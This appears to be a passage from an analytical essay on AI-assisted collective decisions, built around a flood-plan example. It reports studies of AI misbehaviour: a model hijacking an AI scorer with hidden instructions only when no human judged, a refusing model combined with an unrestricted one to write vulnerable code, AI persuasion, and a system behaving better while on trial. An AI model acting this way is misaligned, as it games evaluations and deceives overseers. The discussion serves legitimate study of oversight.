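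Which plan is best can depend on who counts as part of the group. Suppose a fourth district lies downstream and has no seat in the assembly, and the plans would leave it with 2, 2 and 8 units. Including it raises the totals to 21, 20 and 26, and plan C wins. The original three districts can't fairly decide whether to include the fourth by voting among themselves, because the answer depends on who is allowed to vote. A common proposal is to include everyone a decision affects, but nobody knows exactly who that is until the group has narrowed down the plans.

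The decision will also affect future people, who can't take part in it. Some economists discount later benefits and losses. At 3% a year, a loss in a hundred years counts about a nineteenth as much as the same loss today. Discounting may make sense for money, which people can invest in the meantime, but it is much harder to defend for welfare, because drowning is just as bad for someone born later. The plans may also change how many people there will be. Draining a marsh to make room for a thousand new homes, for example, could raise total welfare while lowering the average, and the group would have to decide whether creating more people is a benefit in itself.

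Animals can suffer in a flood, and a cow on a river meadow has at least as much at stake as a person whose fence is there. Counting the cow would require comparing harms across species, which is even less certain than comparing them across districts. But leaving the cow out is also a judgement, because it gives the cow's interests zero weight, and it is probably a worse judgement than an uncertain comparison.

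Yudkowsky would begin with the humans now alive and use their predicted wishes to decide whether to include chimpanzees. He preferred this to fixing the rules permanently on the first try. The weakness is that the chimpanzees' interests count at the start only as far as humans would care about them. If humans wouldn't care enough, nothing in the procedure would reveal the mistake.

### The Habermas Machine

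AI may be able to help people agree on some of these questions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, which built the system.

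Groups of about five people in the UK discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person spent five minutes writing an opinion in private. One language model used these opinions to write many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as if in an election and showed the group some of the leading statements. The participants ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system then wrote revised statements, which the group also ranked. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

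The election counts ranked votes with the Schulze method, which isn't affected by near-copies of an option the way the Borda count is. Arrow's theorem still applies to it. If the three districts ranked their flood plans, the method would return a three-way tie.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* explains why the designers chose rankings. An earlier version of the system used welfare functions, some weighting everyone equally and others counting only the most dissatisfied person. These functions assume that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared, and they may reward people who exaggerate. Rankings avoid the comparison but don't record how strongly each person prefers one option to another.

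To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues made one participant in each of 75 groups the mediator and offered a bonus for every statement that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement in 56% of comparisons, a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer on average, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no reliable difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

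The revised statements beat the first ones in 64% to 68% of comparisons. The process also brought opinions closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of people on one side of a question and the percentage on the other, and this gap grew by about eight points on average. In a group of five, a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60, so eight points is roughly equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. Groups that only read one another's opinions showed no change. But in an exploratory analysis, opinions moved similarly when a human mediator had written the winning statement, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

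Minority views had a proportionate influence on the statements. In groups that disagreed, 29% of people held the minority view, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Participants themselves more often moved toward the majority, which grew in 29–32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20–26%.

Tessler and colleagues then ran an online assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. They found some evidence that opinions shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, for example, rose from 39% to 51%. The same AI system had written every group's statements, so the shift could reflect a slant in the AI. The researchers found no link between the slant of the statements and changes of opinion, but their test could have missed a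 small effect.

All these groups were small, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that a statement designed to please a thousand people could be short and bland. It suggests seating them at 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the results in two further stages. People could inspect every stage. However, if 200 of the thousand held a minority view and two sat at each table, their view might be left out of every table's statement before the statements were combined.

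*Habermolt* (2026) argues that growth is also limited because people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes having AI representatives deliberate for them. The group's agreement would then rest on predictions of what its members would accept. This moves slightly towards Yudkowsky's proposal and has the same weakness if members can't check the predictions.

Other critics object to the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the experiment's statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate. Participants in the Habermas Machine never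 speak to one another. This protects shy people from pressure, but it gives the districts no chance to build the trust they will need when one of them floods.

### Generative social choice

When a group is deeply divided, one shared statement may hide more of its members' views than it conveys. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to produce several statements that represent different parts of the group in proportion to their size.

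Suppose a slate of five statements must represent 100 people. Each statement would represent 20 people, and any 20 people who think alike have a claim to one. An assignment of people to statements fails if at least 20 people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, say "excellent", but all rate the statements assigned to them below that level. Fish and colleagues say a slate has balanced justified representation if at least one assignment avoids this failure.

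The method builds the slate one statement at a time. The model looks for a statement that some group of 20 people would all rate as highly as possible. The program adds it to the slate, sets aside the 20 people who like it best, and repeats with the rest. Fish and colleagues proved that this always produces a representative slate, even compared with statements nobody has thought of, provided the model searches perfectly and predicts everybody's ratings correctly.

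Real models don't predict people's views perfectly. GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6, although it put pairs of different ratings in the right order 87% of the time. A model may also be unable to read everyone's views at once. If it can read only an eighth of them at a time, the number of requests needed to guarantee a representative slate grows exponentially with the size of the group in the worst case. That case is artificial, since it requires a huge supply of statements that each appeal to one arbitrary set of people. If opinions have more structure, random samples are enough, and their size doesn't have to grow with the population.

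In a pilot study, 100 US residents wrote about abortion, and the program turned their views into five statements. Another 100 people then rated these, and 84 of them said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". For five statements that GPT-4o wrote on request from the same survey answers, the figure was 78. The scores were high partly because the researchers assigned people to statements after seeing the ratings, choosing the assignment with the best average. Since a simple request did nearly as well, the main benefit of the method is the guarantee, but the pilot couldn't confirm that it held because the researchers could test each slate only against the statements on the other one. The largest dissatisfied group they found had five people for their own slate and nine for GPT-4o's, while it would have taken a group of 20 to violate the guarantee.

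*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) proved that the guarantee weakens gradually when the model makes mistakes. If the model's predicted ratings can be wrong by one level, a group can complain only when another statement would beat its own by more than two levels. If the statements the model finds have only 80% of the support the best ones would have, a group needs 25 people instead of 20. The paper's version also limits the total length of the slate and divides the words in proportion, so a view held by nine people in ten gets nine tenths of the space.

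They tested it on three sets of drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, a city in Kentucky. It had the best average score on all four, though some of its leads were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o produced both the statements and the scores, and no reviewer or resident rated the results. The scores are therefore a language model's estimate of what people think, which is weaker evidence than the abortion pilot's ratings from real people. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) has a similar limitation, because it selects a few simulated people to represent a larger simulated population. A guarantee that the selected people are representative applies to the actual residents only if the simulations are accurate.

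For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on one another's statements as well as the program's, and that the group adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements exposes a failure. This safeguard doesn't require anyone to trust the model, and any serious use of the method should probably include it.

### Is agreement the same as welfare?

A slate of statements could show the districts how they disagree, but it would not choose a plan. A consensus statement comes closer to a decision, but it also depends on the objective chosen. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a program that builds a statement piece by piece to maximize either the welfare of the least satisfied participant or the product of everybody's welfare. In the flood table, the products are 81, 216 and 160, so B wins. Doubling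 district 3's scores doubles all three products and leaves their order unchanged, so nobody has to choose a common unit. Somebody still has to choose the zero point of each district's scale, because adding ten to each of district 3's scores changes the products to 891, 576 and 560, and A wins.

A popular statement may also be a poor guide to welfare. All three districts could endorse "flood protection should be fair and should put homes first" and still want different plans. Tessler and colleagues say that people may endorse a statement they don't fully agree with because they think the process was fair. Their system doesn't check facts, so a group that is wrong about the embankment may agree on a statement that repeats the error. The district downstream could still lose its homes under a plan that everyone in the room supports.

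Agreement is still useful evidence of what people want, and the search for it may turn up better options. A plan that gave the districts 10, 9 and 6 would leave each of them at least as well off as plan A, B or C would. Every reasonable welfare function would rank it first, so the districts would not have to agree on which function to use. An AI system that found such a plan would help them more than one that wrote a popular statement about the original three.

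Where no such plan exists, people could use these tools to agree on a rule before they know whom it will favour. The districts might agree, for example, that no plan should leave any district below 3 units, which would commit them to rejecting plan A. Their agreement would give whichever plan they then chose an authority that it would lack if a programmer had picked the formula, though it would not prove that B or C is best for the group.

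## Keeping the system to the group's interest

Even if the three districts agree to adopt whichever flood plan gives the highest total welfare, and nobody tries to take over the system, it could still drift from that objective. It observes only measurements and reports of welfare, and its advice can change what people want and what they can do without the system.

### Pushing a measure too far

To compare plans, the system needs something it can count, such as dry cellars or residents' ratings. But a measure that tracks a goal well becomes a worse guide when people or machines try hard to improve the measure itself. This is Goodhart's law, which generalises the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government relies on them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four variants of the law in 2018.

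In the regressional variant, the winning score is partly luck. Suppose the true values of possible plans follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point, and each score adds an independent error with the same distribution. The best-scoring of ten plans then has an average score of about 2.2 but an average true value of only about 1.1. With a thousand plans, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3. A longer search still finds a better plan on average, even though the winning score overstates the plan's value.

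In the extremal variant, a longer search can do harm because it reaches unusual plans for which the measure no longer works. Suppose one plan in 500 exploits a fault in the flood model, so that it outscores every sound plan but is only average. A search of ten plans includes such a plan about 2% of the time, and a search of a thousand includes one about 86% of the time. The winner's true value therefore averages about 1.1 points in the shorter search and only 0.3 in the longer one.

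The causal variant arises when the system changes the measure without changing what the measure used to reflect. Mild floods lead to few insurance claims, so a low number of claims usually indicates little damage. A longer claim form would also reduce the number of claims, but without reducing the damage. In the adversarial variant, somebody else games the measure. For example, a builder who knows that inspectors count dry cellars on 1 March can pump out flooded ones the day before.

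Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI demonstrated the general pattern in 2022. They used one AI model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained other models to imitate its scores. Then they optimised a language model's answers to score highly with the imitations. The scores from the imitations kept rising, while those from the original model rose at first and then fell. Since a model stood in for people, the experiment doesn't show how soon real human judgement would diverge from a measure of it.

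One remedy is to optimise less. If the system picked at random from the best-scoring 50 of the thousand plans, about two of the 50 would be faulty, and the average true value would be about 1.4 points instead of 0.3. However, the districts would give up some of the gain when the measure is sound, and the method fails if faults are common. If one plan in twenty exploited the flood model, faulty plans would fill all 50 places. The districts could also keep a second measure out of the search and use it only to check the winner, which works until somebody starts choosing plans because they pass the check.

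### Reasons to misreport

Districts can change their own reports even more easily than a builder can pump out a cellar. In the flood-plan table, plan A won with a total of 19 against 18 for each of the others. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10, and district 3 reports 0 for A and 10 for B instead of its true scores of 1 and 6. Plan B then wins with 22 against 18.

The others can do the same. If district 1 reports 10 for A and 0 for B, plan A leads again with 19. District 3 can then raise its score for C to 10, and C wins with 24. After a few rounds, the scores no longer measure how much anyone gains or loses.

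Members who rank the options can't exaggerate a score, but they can sometimes gain by ranking the options falsely. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently, in 1973 and 1975, with a theorem closely related to Arrow's. It covers every rule that picks a single winner from the members' rankings without using chance. If members may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, then either one member is a dictator, who always gets their favourite of those options, or in some situation a member does better by reporting a false ranking. Gibbard's version also covers scores and any other kind of report.

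The theorem doesn't establish how often such situations occur. To exploit one, a member has to know roughly how the others will vote and work out what to report. Most voters lack the information and patience for this, but a personal agent could estimate the other districts' preferences from years of public statements, test a thousand possible reports and send the best one.

If a resident's agent already votes in whatever way serves her best, she has less reason to lie to it. But the agents and the voting rule together still turn people's wishes into a choice, so the theorem applies to the whole arrangement. If there is no dictator and at least three plans can win, some resident will sometimes gain by misleading her own agent. The agent might instead infer what she wants from her messages and spending, but people who know this can change what they write and buy.

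Payments can remove the incentive to lie. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, members report how much each option is worth to them, and anyone whose report changes the result pays the amount the others lose as a result. Suppose a point of welfare is worth £1 million in every district. District 3 could still lie to switch the choice from A to B, but districts 1 and 2 would lose 6 points between them. District 3 would then have to pay £6 million for a gain of £5 million, so it does better by telling the truth.

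The mechanism needs a common unit, which the districts may not have. The payments must also leave the group, because refunding them could bring back the incentive to lie. The mechanism fails if members collude. With honest reports, district 1 pays £2 million and district 2 pays £4 million to get plan A. If each adds ten points to its score for A, neither report alone changes the result, so neither district pays anything. People find such pacts hard to arrange and keep secret, but personal agents could arrange thousands of them.

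### Changing what people want

Even an honest report of a preference is a poor guide if the system has changed that preference. An agent that aims to satisfy residents can find a better plan or persuade them to like the one they have. If it persuaded district 3 to rate plan A at 5 instead of 1, the total would rise from 19 to 23, but no one would be any drier. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers who train an agent on residents' ratings reward whatever raises those ratings, including persuasion.

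*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong the influence can be in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or one of several AI models, and rated it again. They didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI models moved it.

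| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a fundraising firm raised the average gift by about 7p, and an AI model by 21p.

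The AI models seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models only tied with the coached debaters. The debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation, judging by the reported increase after coaching, so each of their claims was apparently more persuasive. Accuracy mattered little, as the share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had made things up.

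A later survey makes the results less alarming. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the proposals again. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, so an engineer whom a district has trusted for years might do better against an AI model than the debaters did.

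A temporary shift may still be enough to change a collective decision. Thirteen points out of 100 equals 1.3 points on the districts' scale from 0 to 10, which is more than plan A's one-point lead over plan B. A vote on the afternoon of the conversation could commit the districts to a wall that stands for fifty years. Waiting six months and voting again would remove most of the effect, provided the agents hold no more conversations in the meantime. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect, and some decisions, such as how to respond to a flood tonight, can't wait six months.

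Repetition matters even if each conversation has only a small effect. Suppose residents revise their opinions in rounds, giving 5% weight to an agent whose view never changes and splitting the other 95% equally among themselves. After 45 rounds, the residents' original opinions account for only a tenth of the group's average view, and the agent's view accounts for the rest. Hemmatian and colleagues describe a similar result from research on networks, in which connected groups reliably reach a consensus, but the consensus tracks the truth only if influence is sufficiently dispersed. When one AI model talks to everybody, influence is concentrated in that model.

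The districts could limit agents to a human pace, though this would mean losing useful information. They could also have a random sample of residents deliberate without AI agents and compare their choice with everyone else's. A difference would show that the agents had changed the outcome, but not whether they had informed people or manipulated them. To find out, somebody would have to check what the agents said.

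### Goals that no member has

A group can also pursue a goal that none of its members has. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of termites. It would be odd to say that a single termite has the goal of building a mound, but that goal predicts the colony's behavior very well. The researchers also describe a hypothetical social network where some bots increase engagement and others filter out unwanted posts. Together, the bots might systematically shift users' political views, although nobody gave any of them that aim.

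Such stories are easy to tell about any group, so it helps to have a test. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose one that compares two models of the same group. The detailed model has a separate decision-maker for each member. The simple model replaces them with one decision-maker who has one set of goals and always makes the best available choice. The group counts as a collective agent if the simple model predicts its behaviour correctly, even after someone changes the circumstances. In symbols,

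P(τ(V) after change y) = P(V\* after change ω(y))

V is everything that happens in the detailed model, and V\* is what happens in the simple one. The function τ translates detailed outcomes into simple ones, ω does the same for changes, and P is the probability of each outcome. The equation has to hold for every change that ω can translate. For example, if the price of concrete doubles, the detailed model predicts how each resident and AI agent in a district will respond and which plan the district will back. If treating the district as one person predicts the same plan, and still does when forecasts or preferences change, the district behaves as an agent.

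Their main example combines an actor and a critic, as developers often do when they train AI systems. In the flood system, the actor might propose whichever plan the critic predicts residents will like best, while the critic tries only to predict accurately. Neither has the goal of pleasing residents, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step version, such a pair behaves exactly like a single agent that maximises the reward, here the residents' approval. That agent has a reason to influence the residents' mood as well as to improve the plan. An inspector who examined the actor and critic separately could miss this incentive.

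Shared goals are not enough to make a group a collective agent. Suppose two repair crews get 2 points if both work on the east bank, 1 if both work on the west bank and nothing if they split up. If both are on the west bank, neither gains by moving alone, so they may stay there. A single agent in charge of both crews would send them east.

The voting rule also matters. In a simulation, Jørgensen and colleagues divided 1,000 citizens among five countries, each of which voted on how much to pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels. Compared with assuming no change, treating each country as one agent reduced the prediction error by 95% when countries used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which the researchers call unrealistic, and by 89% when they took the median vote. It increased the error by 9% when each country let a randomly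 chosen citizen decide. A good voting rule can therefore turn a population into something like an agent, which is roughly what the districts want. The test shows whether a group acts as one agent and helps identify its goal, but people still have to judge whether that goal is the one they agreed on.

There is little evidence that groups of advanced AI agents develop goals of their own. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that they knew of no example, and called the discussion speculative. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 clearly coordinated, but coordination alone doesn't meet the criterion for a group having its own goals, and nobody appears to have applied the test to them.

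There is better evidence that combinations of AI models can do things that the models can't or won't do separately. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to generate vulnerable computer code. Single models succeeded less than 3% of the time, but a capable model that refused harmful requests and a weaker one without such limits succeeded 43% of the time together. A person divided the work between them, so the harmful goal came from outside the models.

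The districts could look for hidden goals by changing the forecasts, the budget or the instructions in a copy of the system and seeing which outcome it keeps steering towards. They would need candidate goals to test, since almost any behaviour fits some goal. If the agents come from several companies, there may be no single company with the information needed to test the whole group. Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, members who never adjust their behaviour to circumstances can't form a collective agent in any meaningful sense. That result doesn't cover the flood system, which is useful because its members do adjust.

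### Advice that nobody can check

A system far more capable than its members will sometimes recommend plans that none of them can understand. The districts would lose much of the system's value by rejecting all such plans, but if they accepted every one, nobody would notice if the system relied on a faulty measure or had a hidden goal.

A group can divide the system's plan into parts and check each one. This works well when an answer is easier to check than to find. An accountant can confirm in an hour that a budget adds up, even if the system compared a billion budgets to find it. But checking the parts separately can miss faults in how they interact. Each of a hundred flood walls may be sound, while two of them together send water into a school. A hundred walls form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, too many for people to inspect. Spot checks can also miss rare faults. Inspecting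 ten of the hundred walls at random will find a fault that affects twenty of them about 90% of the time, but a fault in just one only 10% of the time.

AI agents could check every combination, but then the districts would have to trust the agents. Hammond and colleagues trained a small language model on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways to manipulate other models with hidden instructions. They then asked it to write film reviews that would score as high as possible. Although nobody had told it to cheat, it tried to hijack the scorer in 4% of cases when it expected another language model to do the scoring, and obtained a score of 1,000 on a scale from 0 to 10. It never tried this when it expected a human scorer. The 4% rate is little evidence about other systems, because the documents had taught this model the trick.

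Rival advisers reduce how much people have to check. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. Suppose one adviser presents a calculation with a million steps, and the other says the result is wrong. The judge asks whether they agree on the halfway result. If they do, the dispute is in the second half, and if not, it is in the first. After 20 such questions, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check by hand.

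This method fails when the disputed step is a judgement nobody can check, such as how residents will behave in a flood larger than any on record. It also fails if both advisers make the same mistake, as language models often do, or if they collude. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that debaters who effectively form one agent could pursue something other than the truth. The persuasion experiments suggest another problem, since people who read dozens of claims in a few minutes could barely tell which were false. But they heard only one side, and a rival adviser exposing the false claims might have helped.

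A group can try a plan on a small scale without understanding the adviser's reasoning. One district could adopt the new gates for a few winters while the others keep the old ones. But a trial shows only what happens while it runs. If a dangerous flood has a 1% chance each year, a ten-year trial has less than a 10% chance of including one. Some effects also appear only at full scale. One wall may raise the river downstream by an unnoticed centimetre, while fifty could raise it by half a metre. A capable system might also recognise that it is on trial and behave better than it would afterwards.

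### Losing the ability to go back

A bad plan does less damage if the districts can notice it and return to the old arrangement. But after ten good winters, they may have stopped training flood forecasters and closed the planning office, and the system may hold the only complete drainage records. The districts would then be unable to question the system's advice or replace the system.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that whole societies could lose control in this way without any AI system trying to seize power. They think economies and states serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. Payments for labour make up about 60% of US economic output, so a company that wants customers needs people to have wages. A government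 that wants taxes needs productive citizens, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse an order. If AI does the work, much of this dependence disappears, and voters and consumers also lose some of their power.

Their closest historical comparison is with rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A flood system could become less responsive in the same way. While it depends on the farmer's reports about the lower field, it has to keep her content enough to send them. Once sensors in the ditch provide that information, the system can keep working even if her complaints go unanswered.

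Kulveit and colleagues think the process would be hard to stop even if people noticed it. Firms that hand decisions to AI would outcompete those that don't, and could spend some of their profits on influencing laws and public opinion. People may stop learning a skill as soon as they expect a machine to take it over, even before the machine can do it well. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would be safe from poverty but dependent on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

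Their evidence is mostly historical parallels and reasoning about incentives, and they don't estimate how fast the loss of control would happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas in the past people have organised against new technologies, fought over them and changed how others used them. He expects the anticipation of very advanced AI alone to provoke social conflict, perhaps enough to cause a sudden break before the technology arrives.

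This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and give reasons why it might fail. But they don't show that the forces they describe would be stronger than the opposition, and Jedlička doesn't show the reverse. His own list of social mechanisms also includes lock-in, which would help the process along. Timing probably matters a lot. A strike by flood engineers would be effective only while the districts still need them. Jedlička's account seems more plausible if opposition comes early, but at that stage the system is working well and few people see a reason to object.

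Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people still have, limiting how much AI systems acquire, strengthening human control, and finding ways to align whole institutions as well as single AI systems. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Some precautions for a single decision system are simpler. The districts could have people make one decision in ten without AI help, keep a copy of all records outside the system, and let any district leave with its own data.

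Practicing without AI lowers decision quality only slightly at first. If decisions made without AI are 10% worse, making a tenth of all decisions that way lowers the average quality by 1%. If the system improves until unaided decisions are 50% worse, the loss rises to 5%, and some of those decisions will flood homes that the system would have protected. The districts would therefore face the most pressure to give up the practice when they depended on the system most. They could limit it to minor decisions, but then nobody would gain experience with major ones.

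The right to leave also protects a district less than it seems to. A district that leaves gets back control of its own walls and pumps, but its neighbours' walls still affect how much water reaches it. To be safe outside the system, it would need an agreement about what the others may build upstream and an authority outside the system to enforce it.

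## How a faction could take control

A collective decision system can drift from its members' interests by accident, or a faction can steer it away on purpose. The faction doesn't need a majority to do this. It may need to control only one part of the system, such as the list of members, the order of the votes or the software that turns opinions into a result.

### Fake members

Suppose 10,000 residents vote on a wall. Each is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the rest, and everybody votes. The gap between the two sides then has a standard deviation of only 100 votes. If somebody adds 100 fake residents who all vote yes, the wall wins about 84% of the time. With 200 fakes, it wins about 98% of the time. For a bloc of b votes among n other voters, the chance of winning is roughly

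Φ(b / √n)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than x standard deviations above its mean. Because of the square root, a faction needs a smaller share of a larger group to have the same chance of winning. Among a million evenly divided voters, a bloc of 1,000 (0.1 per cent) wins as often as a bloc of 100 among 10,000 (1 per cent).

These assumptions favor the bloc. If each resident has a 52% chance of voting no, the wall trails by about 400 votes on average, and 200 fakes get it passed only about 2% of the time. Real voters also share influences. Suppose last week's news shifts everyone's chance of voting yes from 50% by the same random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The standard deviation of the gap then rises from 100 votes to about 412, and the two blocs win only about 60% and 69% of the time. So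 small blocs matter mainly in close votes. A faction with good AI forecasts of how people will vote could save its fakes for those.

Some aggregation rules are easier to hijack than a majority vote. If 99 people forecast a flood peak of 6 metres, one fake member who enters 106 raises the mean to 7, though the median stays at 6. The "surprisingly popular" method, which is designed to find an informed minority, can also favour a minority that only pretends to be informed. Suppose 700 of 1,000 members correctly say that a wall is sound, and members predict on average that 66% will say so. The method selects "sound" because the actual vote, 70%, is higher than the prediction. If 41 fake members join, say "unsound" and predict that everybody else will say "sound", the "sound" vote falls to 67.2% and the average prediction rises to 67.3%. The method then selects "unsound", even though members voted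 two to one for "sound".

AI makes fake members cheaper to create and harder to spot. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, and that coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write. By this definition, the agents also adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. Detectors catch older kinds of fake account by looking for accounts that post similar things at similar times, which unrelated people rarely do. Agents with their own slang and habits would lack that pattern.

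A swarm can also change how real members vote. People treat a view as better supported when they hear it from several apparently independent sources, but pooled judgements depend for their accuracy on the sources actually being independent. In a conversational swarm with seven rooms, a faction could place one fake resident in each and have all seven make the same claim in different words. The relay agents might then report it as the one point that every room reached independently. Harassment can also shift the result, because driving 100 opponents out of the vote changes the gap as much as adding 100 supporters.

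A faction may not need to join the group to influence it. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to read and attract few human visitors. The network seems to be aimed mainly at the web crawlers that collect text for training language models. If a faction flooded the web with claims about the river in the same way, residents' own agents might repeat them as true.

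There is little evidence so far that any of this changes decisions. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's Twitter operation of 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues use the case to show how cost and speed constrain operations run by hand. But the figures suggest that the operation also had trouble reaching people, which cheaper writing alone wouldn't fix. A collective decision system might solve that problem for the faction, since it gives every participant a place in a conversation and passes their points on.

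In an October 2026 follow-up, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people supply strategy, local knowledge and credibility, while AI produces content in volume, translates it and maintains invented personas. In one state-backed campaign, the switch to AI coincided with a larger output of articles, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility, but neither result measures an effect on votes.

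The follow-up also points out that online opinion can mislead officials even if the fakes persuade nobody. Only about 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Journalists and officials who use social media to gauge public opinion may mistake a manufactured consensus among internet users for the view of the country. A decision system that recruits its members online would have the same weakness.

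### Control of the agenda

A faction can also win by setting the agenda, even when the members and the count are honest. In the flood-plan table, whichever plan enters the voting last wins, so district 1 can get its favourite, plan C, by having members vote first between A and B, then between the winner and C.

When options differ in at least two respects, such as the height of a wall and the compensation for farmers, there is usually, for every option, another that a majority prefers. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that an agenda setter can in that case lead the group from any option to any other through a series of majority votes, as long as people vote sincerely, meaning that they pick whichever of the two options in front of them they prefer.

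Splitting money works in a similar way. Suppose the three districts start by splitting £30 million evenly, and the agenda setter makes three proposals, each against the winner of the last vote.

| | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £10m | £10m | £10m | |
| Proposal 1 | £15m | £15m | £0 | 1 and 2 |
| Proposal 2 | £16m | £0 | £1m | 1 and 3 |
| Proposal 3 | £0 | £1m | £2m | 2 and 3 |

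Two of the three districts gain at every vote, yet all three end up far worse off than they began, and £27 million is lost. If district 1 set the agenda, it would change the second proposal to give itself £29 million and district 3 £1 million, and end the voting there.

People often call McKelvey's result the "chaos theorem". Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I* objects that the name suggests random outcomes, when the theorem is about where an agenda setter can lead a group. An agenda setter would lead the group toward an outcome chosen in advance.

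In practice, an agenda setter's control is limited. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) notes that the setter has to know everybody's preferences, and that voters have to care about tiny differences between options. The setter also has to be free to propose as many options as needed, however strange. If opinions are spread fairly evenly around a centre, moving the group far from it may take an impractically long series of proposals that swing wildly from side to side.

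The order of voting matters even more. Parliaments in the British and American tradition normally vote on the status quo last, so the final proposal has to beat it. If the even split came last, a majority would reject £29 million for district 1, but district 1 could still get £19 million by offering £11 million to district 2 and nothing to district 3.

Voters who think ahead can protect themselves to some extent if the setter has to announce the whole agenda in advance. But *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a setter who can make each proposal after seeing the last result. It calls a decision "manipulable" if, for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another option that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. It proves that when a decision is manipulable, the setter always gets its favourite, given enough rounds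 and a known deadline, even if every voter foresees the whole process.

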